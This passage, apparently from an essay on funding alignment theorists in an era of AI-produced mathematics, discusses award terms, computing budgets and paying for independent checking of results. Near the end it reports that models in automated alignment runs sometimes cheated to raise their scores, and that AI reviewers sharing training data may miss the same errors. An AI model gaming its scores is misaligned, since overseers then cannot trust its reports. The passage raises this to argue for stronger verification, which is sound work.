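Until then, AI may make exploring less attractive by making safe work more productive. The table shows what happens in the grant example if AI speeds up different parts of the work, assuming that the funder forgives failure and that every term still matters.

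| What AI changes | Terms needed before exploring is better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Doubles the yield of the safe approach only | 7 |
| Doubles the yield of both approaches | 3 |
| Halves the time needed to test the new approach | 2 |

Current AI systems do best at well-defined problems, which suggests that the second row applies to much of alignment theory. A theorist could use these systems to steadily produce correct lemmas about a familiar definition, and a funder that counted results would rate that work highly.

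### What this means for the terms of an award

The strongest reason to fund people rather than projects is now that AI may solve the project's problem. After the October release, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Business Insider that OpenAI's results had upended the work of many early-career mathematicians, and suggested that some had lost their whole research programme (reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*). A researcher with a person-based award could move to another problem the next day, while one with a project grant might have to ask permission or return the money. Lemmas are also worse milestones now, because a theorist may be able to buy an AI-generated proof for less than the milestone pays.

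Uncertain timelines are a reason to add a break clause to a long award, but not necessarily to shorten it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Suppose a funder promises a theorist $100,000 a year for seven years, but can stop if AI makes the work pointless. If s, the chance each year that the award continues to the next, is 0.5, the funder would pay for about two years on average. If s is 0.98, it would pay for about 6.6. The funder therefore spends least when long commitments are least useful. The drawback is that $700,000 stays reserved in the meantime, which matters if the funder thinks money is most useful now.

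The clause should depend on events outside the theorist's control. If a disappointing first year could trigger it, the theorist would again lose their income for failing. A forecast would also be a poor trigger, since forecasts can move by a year or more in a few months. A better trigger might be a blind test in which critics from several research agendas preferred definitions written by AI systems to those written by theorists. Even then, the funder could let the theorist switch to directing or checking research done by AI, and pay a year's salary if that didn't work out.

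Salary is no longer a theorist's only large cost, so a personal award also needs some money for computing. At $2,000 per attempt, a budget of $20,000 a year would pay for ten serious attempts at a hard problem, or many more at small lemmas. If only one attempt in 11 succeeded, as in the October release, that would produce about one major result a year. Large efforts would still be out of reach. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing for it, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Theorists should be able to move money between computing and living costs, because neither they nor the funder can predict what a model will cost next year. A funder may also have to negotiate with AI companies to get its grantees access to unreleased models, which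 money can't buy.

Paying people to check results may matter even more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI-generated alignment research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Training tends to remove the mistakes reviewers catch and leave those they miss, and AI systems that share training data may make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same errors, so adding a second copy of the same model as a reviewer helps little.

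Lean removes much of this risk for a proof, but someone still has to check that the code states what the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes didn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

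Experiments are harder to check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of code changes. Researchers who looked through the logs often came away with wrong impressions, and the models sometimes cheated to raise their scores.

A theorist paid $100,000 a year costs about $2,000 a week, roughly what OpenAI claimed to have spent on computing for each of its August results. A funder that pays for computing should therefore expect to spend at least as much on having the results checked, ideally by someone who had no part in the work. It should also count finding a serious error in an important result as a result in itself, since a researcher judged only on new theorems would have little reason to look for errors.
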